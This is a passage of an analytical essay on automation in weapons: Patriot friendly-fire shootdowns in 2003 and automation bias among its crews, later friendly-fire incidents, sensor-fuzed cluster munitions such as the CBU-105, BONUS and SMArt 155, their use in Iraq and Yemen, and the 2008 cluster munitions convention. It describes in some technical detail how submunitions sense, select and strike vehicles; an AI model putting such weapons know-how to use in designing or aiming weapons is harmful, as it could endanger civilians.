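
The Register's *Patriot missile* (2004) published comments by Postol, who thought this explanation raised more questions than it answered. He said the only anti-radiation missile in the theatre was the American HARM, which flies at about 2,000 feet per second, while the Tornado was doing little more than 800. FlightGlobal puts the aircraft 25 kilometres away when the crew fired. A HARM would cover that distance in about 40 seconds and the Tornado in about 100, so a sensible speed threshold should have separated them. Most likely, the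 criteria were broad enough to cover every anti-radiation missile in the world and had no threshold that excluded a jet. If so, the fault was in the criteria, which the computer applied correctly.

The inquiry's summary lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" among the contributory factors. Here "autonomous" means that the crew had no direct voice or data link to battalion headquarters, not that the battery chose its own targets. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought that with the wider air picture, they would probably have recognised the track as a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder.

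The British summary states that the crew, not the computer, launched the missile. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation also found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. According to Bertuccelli's slides, the 2003 shoot-downs were believed to have happened in automatic mode, but the slides give no evidence of this for the Tornado, whereas the inquiry had the crew's statements.

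Accounts also differ on how long the crew had. The British inquiry says about a minute, and adds that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because its flight path was changing. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a study for the Army Research Laboratory, says less than 10 seconds. With so little time, the crew would have had almost no chance to prevent the deaths by waiting, as they could have with a minute. The inquiry's figure fits the distance better, since even a HARM would have needed about 40 seconds to arrive. But Postol infers from the summary that the battery's data recorder was off, which would make any timing depend largely on memory.

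### The F-16, 24 March 2003

The next day, an American F-16 pilot got a warning that a ground radar had locked on to the aircraft. The pilot fired a HARM at the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery about 30 miles south of Najaf. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*.

StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) adds that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launchers on automatic, which would mean nobody was at the consoles to stop a launch. The claim is doubtful. Robert Riggs, a television reporter who was with the battery, said that everyone there mistook the HARM's explosion for an Iraqi mortar attack. StrategyPage may have misreported this as real mortar fire before the explosion.

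Patriot did not fire in this case, and the pilot made the final error. But if Postol is right that the HARM was the only anti-radiation missile in the theatre, Patriot crews were defending themselves against a weapon that only their own side had.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They had batteries keep the automatic mode on but put the launchers on standby, so that no missile could be fired until someone made a launcher ready again.

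According to Hawley, on 2 April the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track that investigators later attributed to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at the battalion's control centre ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. The batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first launcher to become ready fired at once. The director either did not know they were in that mode or forgot under pressure.

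The interceptors were PAC-3s, a new type that destroys its target by hitting it and uses its own radar seeker for the final approach. There was no missile to find, and the interceptors homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

Other accounts give people a larger role. Central Command's investigation found that two Patriot batteries had misidentified the jet as a missile and that soldiers had broken launch procedures, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, though the published summary did not explain how. AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* says an operator fired two missiles, but it also wrongly assigns the battery to the Navy, which makes it less reliable. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the target, which fits the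 Tornado shootdown much better than the F/A-18 one.

Hawley's version is the most convincing for the F/A-18, because it gives a mechanism and Hawley studied the inquiry's documents. It also explains why others might describe the event differently, since a person gave the order that led directly to the launch but nobody decided to fire. The standby setting was meant to put a human decision back into the sequence, but the person who gave the order did not realise they were making one.

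An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptors after launch. Hawley considered this unfair because the evidence that seemed clear to the board afterwards had not been clear at the time, and the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, told the Washington Post that he did not hold the soldiers responsible (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

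The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then withdrew the crews' authority to fire without permission, even in self-defence. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq had no more missiles for Patriot to intercept.

### Ghost tracks

Postol offered an explanation of where false missiles might come from. Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, starts from two similar radars working near each other in the same mode. A radar measures range by timing the gap between sending a pulse and receiving the echo. Suppose radar A's pulse bounces off an aircraft and reaches radar B, and B's computer treats it as an echo of B's own pulse. The computer then puts the object at the wrong distance. The error is

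½ (c·Δt + ΔR),

where c is the speed of light, Δt is how much later A sent its pulse than B, and ΔR is how much farther the aircraft is from A than from B. A timing difference of a ten-thousandth of a second is enough to put the ghost 15 kilometres from the real aircraft.

The formula also shows how a ghost could look like a missile even when the aircraft is flying normally. If the timing difference grows by ten millionths of a second every second, the ghost moves at about 1,500 metres per second relative to the aircraft, which is close to the speed of a Scud.

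Some evidence supports this. John Pike of GlobalSecurity.org, a Washington think tank, told MIT Technology Review that the Army had never planned to operate so many Patriot batteries so close together. Riggs watched operators struggle with false ballistic missile tracks. Once, a Raytheon technician ran into a command post shouting at the crew not to shoot. Hawley's account of interference on 2 April is also consistent with a ghost. A ghost would help to reconcile that account with Central Command's finding, since the false track would have come from a real aircraft's echo.

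But this explanation is still a guess, as Postol's title says. The detailed investigations are classified, and interference can take other forms. The explanation also does not cover the Tornado, which the British inquiry treats as a real object that the computer tracked and misclassified. It would not account for the interceptors' behaviour either. Postol argued that they should have searched for a target only in a limited area, and that their sharp changes of course towards the friendly jets pointed to a separate fault in their homing.

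### Nine missiles and 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence in 2003 "a substantial success". Patriot batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. The board counted eight interceptions as certain and the ninth as probable, and none of the missiles did any damage. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told SpaceNews that Patriot had probably saved hundreds of lives.

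This is a serious reply to Patriot's critics, although Spring's figure is only an estimate. The Iraqi missiles were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight. But the board thought they were a reasonable test because they had a short range and had to be intercepted high up in case they carried chemical warheads. Iraq also fired several other missiles that Patriot did not target, and the Army's history does not fully explain why, according to Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*.

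In the 2003 Iraq war, US Patriot units fired on 11 targets, nine missiles and two friendly aircraft, which gives the 18 percent fratricide rate in Hawley's 2007 study. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of major combat, so Patriot shot down only about one aircraft per 20,000 sorties.

Both figures are correct. They are compatible because there were more than 4,000 friendly sorties for every hostile missile. Suppose the computer mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 5,000 sorties. Over 41,000 sorties, it would raise about eight false alarms, compared with nine real missiles. A crew that fired at everything the computer labeled a missile would then be wrong almost half the time, even though the computer classified 99.98 percent of the friendly aircraft correctly.

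The board noted that Patriot's largely automatic procedures, and crews trained to trust the software, suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. It also found that the encrypted friend-or-foe system had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share their tracks as planners assumed, which could leave a battery "very much alone". The board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training.

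Raytheon's spokesman told SpaceNews the board's report confirmed that Patriot had performed as designed. That may well be true of how the system classified the Tornado, but it is hardly reassuring.

Bertuccelli asked why crews who had seen ghost tracks still left the system in automatic mode. One reason may be that missing a missile with a chemical warhead could kill thousands, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten. If a miss would kill 1,000 people and a mistaken shot would kill 10, firing would result in fewer expected deaths whenever the chance that the track is real exceeds about 1 percent. Under these assumptions, a crew could reasonably leave the system in automatic mode even if they knew it was often wrong.

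That reasoning may apply to the false ballistic missile on 2 April, but not to the Tornado. An anti-radiation missile threatened the battery's radar and the few people near it, so the lives at risk on each side were roughly equal. The Army nevertheless trained its crews to fire early at both kinds of threat.

### Supervising a machine that is usually right

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to get operators to be vigilant at the right moment. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Hawley led the study that followed.

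Hawley argues that supervising an automatic system is a different job from operating a manual one, and in important ways harder. An operator who identifies and engages targets by hand has to follow the situation constantly. A supervisor has little to do until the computer makes a mistake, and by then the supervisor's attention has drifted and it takes time to work out what is happening. Long stretches without a mistake make this worse, because the supervisor learns to see checking as a waste of effort. Skills also fade without use, and the situations where they matter most are the hardest to reproduce in a simulator.

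The resulting error is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it. In a 2007 study, Hawley blamed the Army for it rather than the soldiers. Operational tests had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but the information did not reach crews or change their training. Instructors taught drills, and units judged soldiers on how well they performed them. The Army's board of inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

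Automation can therefore increase the need for training, although armies often buy it hoping to need less. To overrule the computer sensibly, a supervisor must know how it reaches its conclusions and when they are likely to be wrong. A crew without that knowledge can only accept them. Hawley calls an automated system with such a crew "a de facto fully automated system", whatever mode it is in.

The Tornado shootdown in 2003 is stronger evidence of automation bias than the F/A-18 shootdown that year. The Patriot crew in the Tornado case accepted a wrong classification within the time they had, but they also had little to check it against. They had no link to headquarters, the aircraft's transponder did not reply, and their rules allowed them to fire. Better-trained soldiers might have noticed that the "missile" was flying like a jet on approach to an airfield. In the F/A-18 case, the tactical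 director did not accept the computer's conclusion, but tried to prepare for a launch without ordering one and misunderstood what the launchers would do. That supports Hawley's criticism that the design lacks points at which people can intervene more than it supports the criticism of excessive trust.

The 1992 paper strengthens the case for Hawley's general view because it preceded the two accidents. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation told Hawley that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war. Hawley claims only that researchers can foresee the kinds of error that will occur, not when or how often. Similar errors also appeared when the Army tested revised Patriot software in 2006, and Hawley's team still saw frequent fratricides and near-fratricides in the simulated battles.

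The Navy's handling of Aegis suggests that these problems depend partly on the organisation. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, according to Kahn and colleagues, while on an Aegis ship several qualified sailors work on identifying a track even when the computer could do it. After 2003 the Army tested a larger command post for Patriot battalions, similar to an Aegis ship's combat information centre, because it thought two people in a van were no longer enough. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Army, since a cruiser has room for a large crew and its commander can practise for months with the same people, while Army postings tend to move Patriot operators on before they become expert. The crew of the Aegis cruiser Vincennes had all these advantages and still shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

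Hawley would keep the automatic mode, since a mass missile attack might require it, but recommends building trust from experience, situation by situation, and training crews on hard cases. By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot could be wrong, added oversight to its firing decisions and taught crews to question a classification. But it had not lengthened training much, and operators still made similar mistakes when a test departed from the script. Hawley was also no longer sure what training would be adequate, and thought it unreasonable in many respects to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably.

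### Friendly fire since 2022

Recent accidents have revived the comparison with 2003, sometimes before anyone knew the cause. Early on 2 March 2026, local time, in the opening days of the US war with Iran, three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait during an attack by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses" and said the cause was under investigation.

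Many readers took that to mean a ground battery. Three days later, New Lines Magazine's *A 'Friendly Fire' Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* (2026) treated a Kuwaiti Patriot as the likely cause and recalled the earlier Patriot shootdowns of a Tornado and an F/A-18. But the Wall Street Journal had already reported, citing people familiar with the initial findings, that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 shot down all three jets. Janes called that claim uncorroborated, while Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* cites another report that an F/A-18 shot them down, firing three missiles. If these reports are right, a pilot chose the targets, and the accident has little to do with automatic air defence.

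The Navy has published more about the cruiser Gettysburg, which shot down an F/A-18 in December 2024. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* describes a command investigation that found commanders had recognised the danger too late to send "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire. This human safeguard needs no change to the ship's software, but it works only if someone recognises the mistake in time.

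On 4 December 2026, another American aircraft shot down an F-16 near the Strait of Hormuz, again during Iranian drone and missile attacks. The pilot ejected and survived. Toropin (2026) reports in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* that the Pentagon announced two days later that it would stop using the term "friendly fire" and call such events "incorrect targeting".

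## Cluster munitions that detect their own targets, since 1992

After an aircraft drops a sensor-fuzed bomb, the bomb breaks up into dozens of parts. Each part searches the ground with its own sensors for a few seconds and fires at a vehicle that matches its target profile. The aircraft's crew cannot call off the attack once they have dropped the bomb, whereas a Patriot crew that doubts its computer can hold fire or abort an interceptor in flight.

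These weapons share the name "cluster munition" with an older, much cruder kind that opens in the air and scatters bomblets, which explode on impact and detect nothing. *Unacceptable Harm* (Borrie, 2009), a history of the treaty that banned most of the older kind, describes a French artillery shell that spreads 63 bomblets of 244 grams each over 10,000 to 18,000 square metres, or one for every 160 to 290 square metres. If the bomblets fell at random, a tank with a roof of 25 square metres would have an 8 to 15 percent chance of being hit. Gunners therefore must fire many such shells to destroy a few vehicles, and every shell can leave duds that kill people later.

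*Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021), a study for the consultancy Armament Research Services, defines a sensor-fuzed submunition as one that finds, identifies and attacks a target by itself, and does not attack if it finds none. The designers of these submunitions wanted to hit more vehicles with fewer munitions and to leave fewer duds, which endanger an advancing army as well as civilians. Unexploded submunitions killed at least 25 US military personnel in the 1991 Gulf War.

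### From the bomb to the vehicle

The US company Textron Systems developed the CBU-97 with the Air Force, mainly to attack columns of armoured vehicles. Production began in 1992. The bomb weighs about 420 kilograms and holds ten canisters, each carrying four discs that Textron calls Skeets. Each disc is 13 centimetres across and weighs 3.4 kilograms.

Above the target area, an explosive charge cuts the bomb's casing into panels, and an airbag pushes out five canisters from the front and then five from the back. Each canister opens a small parachute and then a larger one, which turns it upright. At a set height the canister drops its parachute, and the four discs swing out from its sides. A rocket motor stops its fall, lifts it and makes it spin. The canister then releases the discs, which fly off in different directions, still spinning.

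A disc also wobbles as it flies, so its sensors sweep over a patch of ground. The first version had only an infrared sensor, which detects heat such as that of an engine. A later version added a laser that measures changes in height, such as the step from a road to the roof of a vehicle. If the readings match the target profile, an explosive charge goes off behind a copper plate and folds it into a slug called an explosively formed penetrator. Such slugs typically travel at more than 2 kilometres per second. The disc fires from above, where a tank's armour is thinnest, without steering towards the vehicle.

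The copper plate also forms sixteen smaller penetrators around the main one, so a disc that selects one vehicle may also hit people and unarmoured vehicles nearby.

A disc that finds no match destroys itself after 8 seconds or at about 15 metres above the ground. If that mechanism fails, its battery is supposed to run down within minutes and leave it inert. Together the 40 discs search an area of about 460 by 150 metres, and a single release can lead to up to 40 separate attacks.

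### What the pilot knows

The pilot, or whoever directs the aircraft, chooses where and when to release the bomb, based on a judgement that enemy vehicles are in the area and that nothing else there is likely to trigger the discs. The CBU-105, a CBU-97 with a tail kit that corrects for wind, makes it easier to place the search area accurately, and half of these bombs should arrive within 26 metres of the aim point. The tail kit does not affect what the discs attack within that area.

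Aircraft can release the bomb from heights between 60 and 6,100 metres. From the upper limit, the fall alone can take more than half a minute, long enough for a vehicle to enter or leave the area. The pilot does not know which vehicles the discs will hit, or how many. The disc's electronics determine this by comparing heat and, in the later version, height with the stored profile. These readings do not show who is in a vehicle or what it is being used for.

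Civilian vehicles have hot engines too, and Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) names tractors, lorries and school buses as possible mistaken targets. A laser that rejects objects of the wrong height might exclude a school bus, but perhaps not a tractor. According to Jenzen-Jones, newer submunitions are better at distinguishing military from civilian vehicles, while older ones still in service have only a limited ability to do so.

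How much of the selecting the discs do also depends on what the pilot has seen. If the pilot drops the bomb on an armoured column in open country, a person has chosen the group of targets and the discs only pick vehicles within it. This is close to what US policy calls a semi-autonomous weapon. If the pilot drops it on a place where enemy vehicles might be, the discs do much more of the selecting, although their software is the same. The second use is hard to reconcile with Sari's view that the duty to verify a target applies to the actual object under attack, because nothing singles out that object until a disc does, and by then no person can check it.

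The ICRC wants users to tightly limit the area and time in which autonomous weapons operate. The CBU-97 does well on both, since its discs search about seven hectares for seconds. But these limits protect civilians only if the commander has good information about that area and acts on it.

### BONUS and SMArt 155

Two European artillery shells work the same way on a smaller scale. The Swedish-French BONUS and the German SMArt 155 both fit ordinary 155-millimetre guns, and each releases two submunitions. Armies acquired them around 2000.

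| | BONUS (Mk II) | SMArt 155 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of each submunition | 6.5 kg | 6 to 7 kg |
| Descent | Small fixed wings | Parachute |
| Sensors | Infrared and laser | Infrared and millimetre-wave radar |
| Search area | 32,000 m² | 35,000 m² |
| If it finds no target | Destroys itself | Destroys itself |

A BONUS submunition falls at 45 metres per second and turns 15 times a second, so it drops 3 metres with each turn. Its sensors trace a shrinking spiral over the ground and cover the whole search area in less than four seconds. It can fire its slug from up to 200 metres away. At 2 kilometres per second, the slug covers that distance in a tenth of a second. A vehicle at 50 kilometres per hour moves only about 1.4 metres in that time.

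Wings make the submunition fall fast, so people below have less time to react and the wind has less time to push it off course. A parachute is simpler and allows a slower spin, but it drifts more. The sensors also differ. BONUS fires only if an object's heat signal and three-dimensional shape are both suitable, and rejects anything too high, too low or too wide. SMArt combines heat sensing with radar.

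Either shell carries only two explosive charges but searches a larger area than the French shell's 63 bomblets cover. If there are no vehicles below, it should do little damage, whereas the French shell's bomblets explode regardless. This is the best argument for sensor-fuzed weapons, and it depends on the sensors rejecting objects that aren't targets and on the self-destruct mechanism working.

### Iraq, 2003

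US forces first used the CBU-105 in combat during the invasion of Iraq. As American and Kurdish troops advanced on Kirkuk in April 2003, they met armoured vehicles, artillery, supply vehicles and infantry along a four-kilometre ridge. John Knight, an Air Force controller with the ground troops, called in several kinds of weapon, including 16 CBU-105s carrying a total of 640 discs. Knight said the CBU-105s destroyed more enemy vehicles in five minutes than 16 conventional bombs could have, and had a "zero dud rate".

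These claims come from Textron's promotional material, and Jenzen-Jones notes that evidence from real use plainly contradicts the claim about duds. Human Rights Watch (2016), a campaign group that co-founded the Cluster Munition Coalition, reports multiple failures in Iraq that left unexploded ordnance. The claim about destroyed vehicles is more plausible because the ridge matched the conditions the bomb's designers had in mind, with many military vehicles close together and a trained observer nearby.

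The US Army also fired a sensor-fuzed artillery shell in that war, the M898 SADARM, short for "sense and destroy armor". The Army had already stopped buying it because of its cost and unreliable submunitions. Two artillery officers, Nicolle and Torrence, reported that 108 shells destroyed 48 vehicles, and that commanders began asking for SADARM instead of massed artillery. Each shell carries two submunitions, so this is 48 vehicles for 216 submunitions, or 22 percent. Some of the other submunitions may have worked properly but found no target and destroyed themselves as intended, or hit a vehicle that was already burning.

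A little public evidence existed by the time governments were negotiating a ban on cluster munitions. Human Rights Watch (2008) told a conference in Wellington that only one type of sensor-fuzed weapon had been used, and that no public record existed of its effect. This overlooked either SADARM or the CBU-105, and the artillery officers' figures had been public since 2003. Those figures give the number of vehicles destroyed, but not how many submunitions failed or whether any of the vehicles were civilian.

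### Yemen, 2015 and 2016

The best evidence on failures comes from Yemen, where a Saudi-led coalition began bombing Houthi forces in March 2015. Human Rights Watch documented at least six CBU-105 airstrikes by February 2016. Its dated list of cluster munition attacks puts five of the six between April and December 2015.

On 27 April 2015, a CBU-105 attack near the village of al-Amar wounded at least two civilians. It was market day, and a witness quoted by The World (2015) said hundreds of people fled when they saw parachutes, leaving their cars and livestock behind. On 12 December, another attack, at a port in Hodaida governorate, injured a woman and two children in their homes. Human Rights Watch found no armoured vehicles, intact or destroyed, at any of the strike sites it documented. It is unlikely that someone had removed wrecks from every site before the researchers arrived.

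The attack with the fullest physical evidence hit a cement factory's quarry in Amran governorate on 15 February 2016. The nearest military base was more than two kilometres away, though factory staff said Houthi forces had occupied a few huts along the quarry road. A journalist who watched from a roof saw some of the small munitions explode in the air and others explode when they hit the mountain. Workers later photographed three canisters that had not released all their discs. One still held all four, and the other two held two each. A ninth unexploded disc lay loose on the ground.

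If these remnants came from a single bomb, 9 of its 40 discs, or 23 percent, failed to explode. If they came from two bombs, the failure rate is 11 percent. Both rates are far above the less than 1 percent that the manufacturer claimed and US export policy required. This is only one attack, and people may be more likely to report canisters that failed than those that worked. But Human Rights Watch found canisters with discs still attached after two other attacks.

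However, these failures might not have broken the US rule. The 2008 policy allows the export of cluster munitions that leave no more than 1 percent unexploded "after arming". According to Jenzen-Jones, a disc cannot arm until its canister has spun at the right rate and released it. Eight of the nine discs at the quarry were still attached, so they had probably never armed and would not count, though the loose disc might. The rule therefore ignores failures before arming, although a canister with four explosive charges is still a hazard to whoever finds it lying on a road.

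Bomb disposal experts whom Jenzen-Jones consulted judged the discs "orders of magnitude safer" to handle than other submunitions, because an unarmed disc or one with a dead battery is much less likely to go off when someone disturbs it. Jenzen-Jones warns that this also makes it easier for armed groups to collect and reuse the explosives.

It is less clear why the discs that did explode injured people. They may have detected civilian vehicles, or found no target and destroyed themselves. Jenzen-Jones notes that it is an open question whether the warhead still forms its penetrator when a disc self-destructs. If it does, a disc that has correctly rejected everything beneath it will still fire a slug at the ground from 15 metres up if it is pointing down. Self-destruction would then reduce the danger from duds but endanger anyone below at the time.

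A Textron spokesman said the weapon was made to attack armoured vehicles and that the company was "not in the plane dropping the bomb". That is fair, since the coalition chose the sites. US export terms allowed the bomb's use only against clearly defined military targets and away from places where civilians normally live. The sensors in its discs cannot detect whether the user is keeping to those terms. The coalition's spokesman admitted one use of the CBU-105, against a camp in Hajja governorate in April 2015. Human Rights Watch lists no CBU-105 attack in that governorate, so this was probably an additional attack.

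The US Air Force last bought the weapon in 2007, but Textron kept making it for export, including 1,300 CBU-105s for Saudi Arabia. In 2016 the company said it would stop making the weapon, citing weak demand and the controversy over cluster munitions.

The European shells had not yet been used in combat when Jenzen-Jones wrote in 2021. Ukrainian artillery has fired both BONUS and SMArt 155 at Russian vehicles since 2022. Videos of burning vehicles show that the shells can work in combat, but they are poor evidence of how often they do, because people rarely publish videos of shells that find no target.

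### The exemption of 2008

The Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of cluster munitions. It defines them as conventional munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. The definition excludes several kinds of munition, including those that release only smoke or flares and those designed exclusively for air defence.

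The exclusion that matters for sensor-fuzed weapons is Article 2(2)(c). It covers a munition that has five characteristics "in order to avoid indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". The munition must have all five, so failing one is enough to bring it under the ban. Jenzen-Jones tested several weapons against them:

| Condition | CBU-105 | BONUS |
|---|---|---|
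| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | No: 40 discs | Yes: 2 |
| Each weighs more than 4 kg | No: 3.4 kg | Yes: 6.5 kg |
| Each is designed to detect and engage a single target object | Yes | Yes |
| Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism | Yes | Yes |
| Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature | Yes | Yes |
| Result | Banned | Exempt |

SMArt 155 also meets all five conditions, so parties to the convention such as Germany, France and Sweden can keep these shells. The United Arab Emirates has CBU-105s but has not joined the convention. It told campaigners in 2016 that it was not using the CBU-105s because the convention bans them.

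The CBU-105 meets the condition on target detection, though perhaps less clearly than the table suggests. Jenzen-Jones notes that each disc fires several penetrators and could hit more than one target. Textron does not regard the discs as submunitions. If the canisters were the submunitions instead, each would weigh 29 kilograms, and the bomb might fall outside the convention's definition of a cluster munition. But the discs fit its definition of an explosive submunition, which is something that a cluster munition releases and that works by detonating an explosive charge.

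The Russian RBK-500 SPBE-D bomb releases 15 sensor-fuzed submunitions of 17 kilograms each, and the convention bans it only because it carries too many. A Russian rocket that carries five of the same submunitions would be exempt, according to Jenzen-Jones. The limit applies to each munition rather than to a whole attack, so a battery can fire 20 BONUS shells, which release 40 submunitions, as many as one CBU-105, without breaking the convention.

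Critics cited by Jenzen-Jones call the limits on number and weight largely arbitrary, because nobody can show that either one prevents indiscriminate area effects or reduces the risk from duds. During the negotiations, the ICRC had defended the minimum weight, saying it would stop states from making up for a limit on numbers by other means and would "future-proof" the convention. The number also matters for human control. A gunner who fires one BONUS shell starts at most two attacks that nobody will check and must fire again to start more, while a pilot who drops one CBU-105 may start 40.

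### What the negotiators accepted

The negotiations began from a broad definition, so any state that wanted to keep a weapon had to argue for its exclusion. Supporters of the exemption stressed the difference between attacking an area and attacking a vehicle. According to the Dublin Diplomatic Conference's *Summary Record of Eleventh Session of the Committee of the Whole* (2008), Germany said the aim was to ban munitions for area targets and allow those for point targets. Britain wanted exempt weapons to meet clear conditions based on point targets or internal guidance. Norway proposed adding a minimum weight as a condition, and France supported the proposal.

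About a dozen delegations would have preferred no such exemption. Spain and Finland objected to numerical limits, and Morocco found "point target" too vague. Venezuela said there was no evidence that having all the listed features would prevent a munition from being indiscriminate. Human Rights Watch had raised a similar objection in Wellington, repeating a warning from the weapons expert Colin King that the "point target" might easily be a civilian vehicle. It argued that governments should have to prove the weapons safe.

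The final text addressed some of these objections. It replaced "point target" with "a single target object", and it requires all five conditions together, as Germany and others had suggested. It did not address the objection about civilian vehicles, because the target object need not be military. A submunition that reliably detected and hit single buses would meet the single-target condition. Using it that way would still be unlawful, but under the general law of war rather than this convention.

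One interpretation of the agreement is that states accepted target selection by machine as a humanitarian gain. The purpose clause supports this, since it lists target detection among the features meant to avoid indiscriminate area effects. The German position also supports it, as does the comparison between two submunitions that search for a vehicle and 63 bomblets that explode wherever they land.

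The convention's text does not fit well with the other interpretation, that states wanted only to limit unexploded remnants. Two of the five conditions do deal directly with duds, and Jenzen-Jones thinks these are the ones that greatly reduce the danger. But the text names area effects alongside unexploded submunitions, and the condition on detecting a single target would be unnecessary if duds were the only concern. The convention would still ban a bomblet that always destroyed itself but could not detect a target, even though it would leave no remnants.

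The first interpretation is therefore closer to the text, but the delegates were only comparing sensor-fuzed weapons with bomblets that have no sensors. In the debate on 26 May they argued about accuracy, reliability, numbers and weight, which are all reasons to prefer one cluster munition to another. They could prefer a submunition that detects vehicles to one that detects nothing without taking a view on whether it is as good as a person who looks at each vehicle. The convention also bans the CBU-105 even though its discs detect their own targets, so states did not treat that ability as sufficient for an exemption.

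The exemption also does not limit where or for how long a submunition may search. The draft that delegates discussed on 26 May referred to a "pre-defined area", and Spain asked for a definition of the term, but the final text omits the term. In practice, gravity and the self-destruction timer keep the search short. A future munition that could stay in the air longer would not obviously fail any of the five conditions if it carried few enough submunitions and they were heavy enough.

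Article 36's *Autonomous weapons*, expanded from Richard Moyes's remarks at a meeting on the convention, warns of this kind of growth. Moyes uses "partition" to mean the area and time in which a weapon operates alone. A commander can defend almost any weapon, even one that attacks every human shape, by claiming that only lawful targets are inside the partition. Once states accept small partitions, Moyes sees no clear point at which they would refuse larger ones. Moyes knew of no state that had said sensor-fuzed weapons must not be used where civilian objects could trigger them.

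The risk of a slippery slope may be smaller than Moyes suggests. A larger area or a longer search makes the commander's claim harder to support, because more things can enter the area unnoticed, and existing law already requires commanders to take precautions. But the law helps little when nobody enforces it. In Yemen, pilots dropped the CBU-105 beside a market and on a port, even though its partition was about as small as a designer could make it.

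### The convention in 2026

The convention had 112 parties in September 2026, plus 12 states that had signed but not ratified it, according to Human Rights Watch's *Cluster Munitions Ban Treaty Under Pressure* (2026). Vanuatu was the latest to join, in September 2025. The United States, Russia, Ukraine, China and Israel have not joined. Human Rights Watch knows of no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any party since states adopted the convention in 2008.

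Lithuania became the first party to leave the convention when its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025 (Cluster Munition Monitor, *Major Findings*, 2025). At least 47 countries condemned the decision, according to Human Rights Watch (2025). The convention already allowed Lithuania to acquire BONUS and SMArt 155, but withdrawal freed it to acquire the weapons that the convention bans, including ordinary bomblets.

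States outside the convention have continued to use cluster munitions, including Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine between mid-2025 and mid-2026. At least 1,063 people were recorded as killed or injured in 2025, one of the highest annual totals since the Cluster Munition Coalition began its reports. Civilians made up 87 percent of the casualties whose status was known. The National's *Wars in Ukraine and Middle East fuel casualties from cluster munitions* (2026) also reports new production, including a three-year Israeli contract with the United States.

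The parties held their third review conference in Laos in September 2026 and condemned any use of cluster munitions by anyone, according to Agence Kampuchea Presse's *Third Review Conference Condemns Cluster Munitions Use* (2026). A Cambodian official quoted there said Thai forces had fired M42, M46 and M85 submunitions into Cambodia. All three are ordinary bomblets without target-detecting sensors.

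## Missiles, drones and guns that search for targets, 1982 to 2016

The discs of a sensor-fuzed bomb search about seven hectares for a few seconds, so they are little use unless someone already knows that vehicles are there. From the 1980s, armed forces also developed weapons that could search many square kilometres for minutes or hours. A commander could send one to an area where a target was likely to be.

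Work calls them "bounded search weapons", because people set the area, the duration and the class of target in advance. Within those bounds, the weapon searches for and selects a particular ship, radar or vehicle, whereas Phalanx fires only at things that approach the ship it protects. Few such weapons entered service. In several cases, the armed forces that had paid for one cancelled it or put a person back in control.

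### The Tomahawk anti-ship missile

The first version of the US Navy's Tomahawk to enter service, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM), was meant to sink ships, although the Tomahawk is best known for attacking buildings on land. The TASM went to surface ships in 1982 and to submarines in 1983, according to a history from the U.S. Naval Institute. It could fly about 460 kilometres, much farther than a ship's sensors could reach. The crew therefore relied on a helicopter or patrol aircraft to find the target, which could move before the missile arrived.

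At 880 kilometres per hour, TASM took about 31 minutes to reach its full range. A ship making 30 knots can travel 29 kilometres in that time, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,600 square kilometres when the missile arrived. The area grows with the square of the flight time. For a missile of the same speed fired from 60 nautical miles, the range of the Navy's Harpoon, the circle would cover only about 150 square kilometres.

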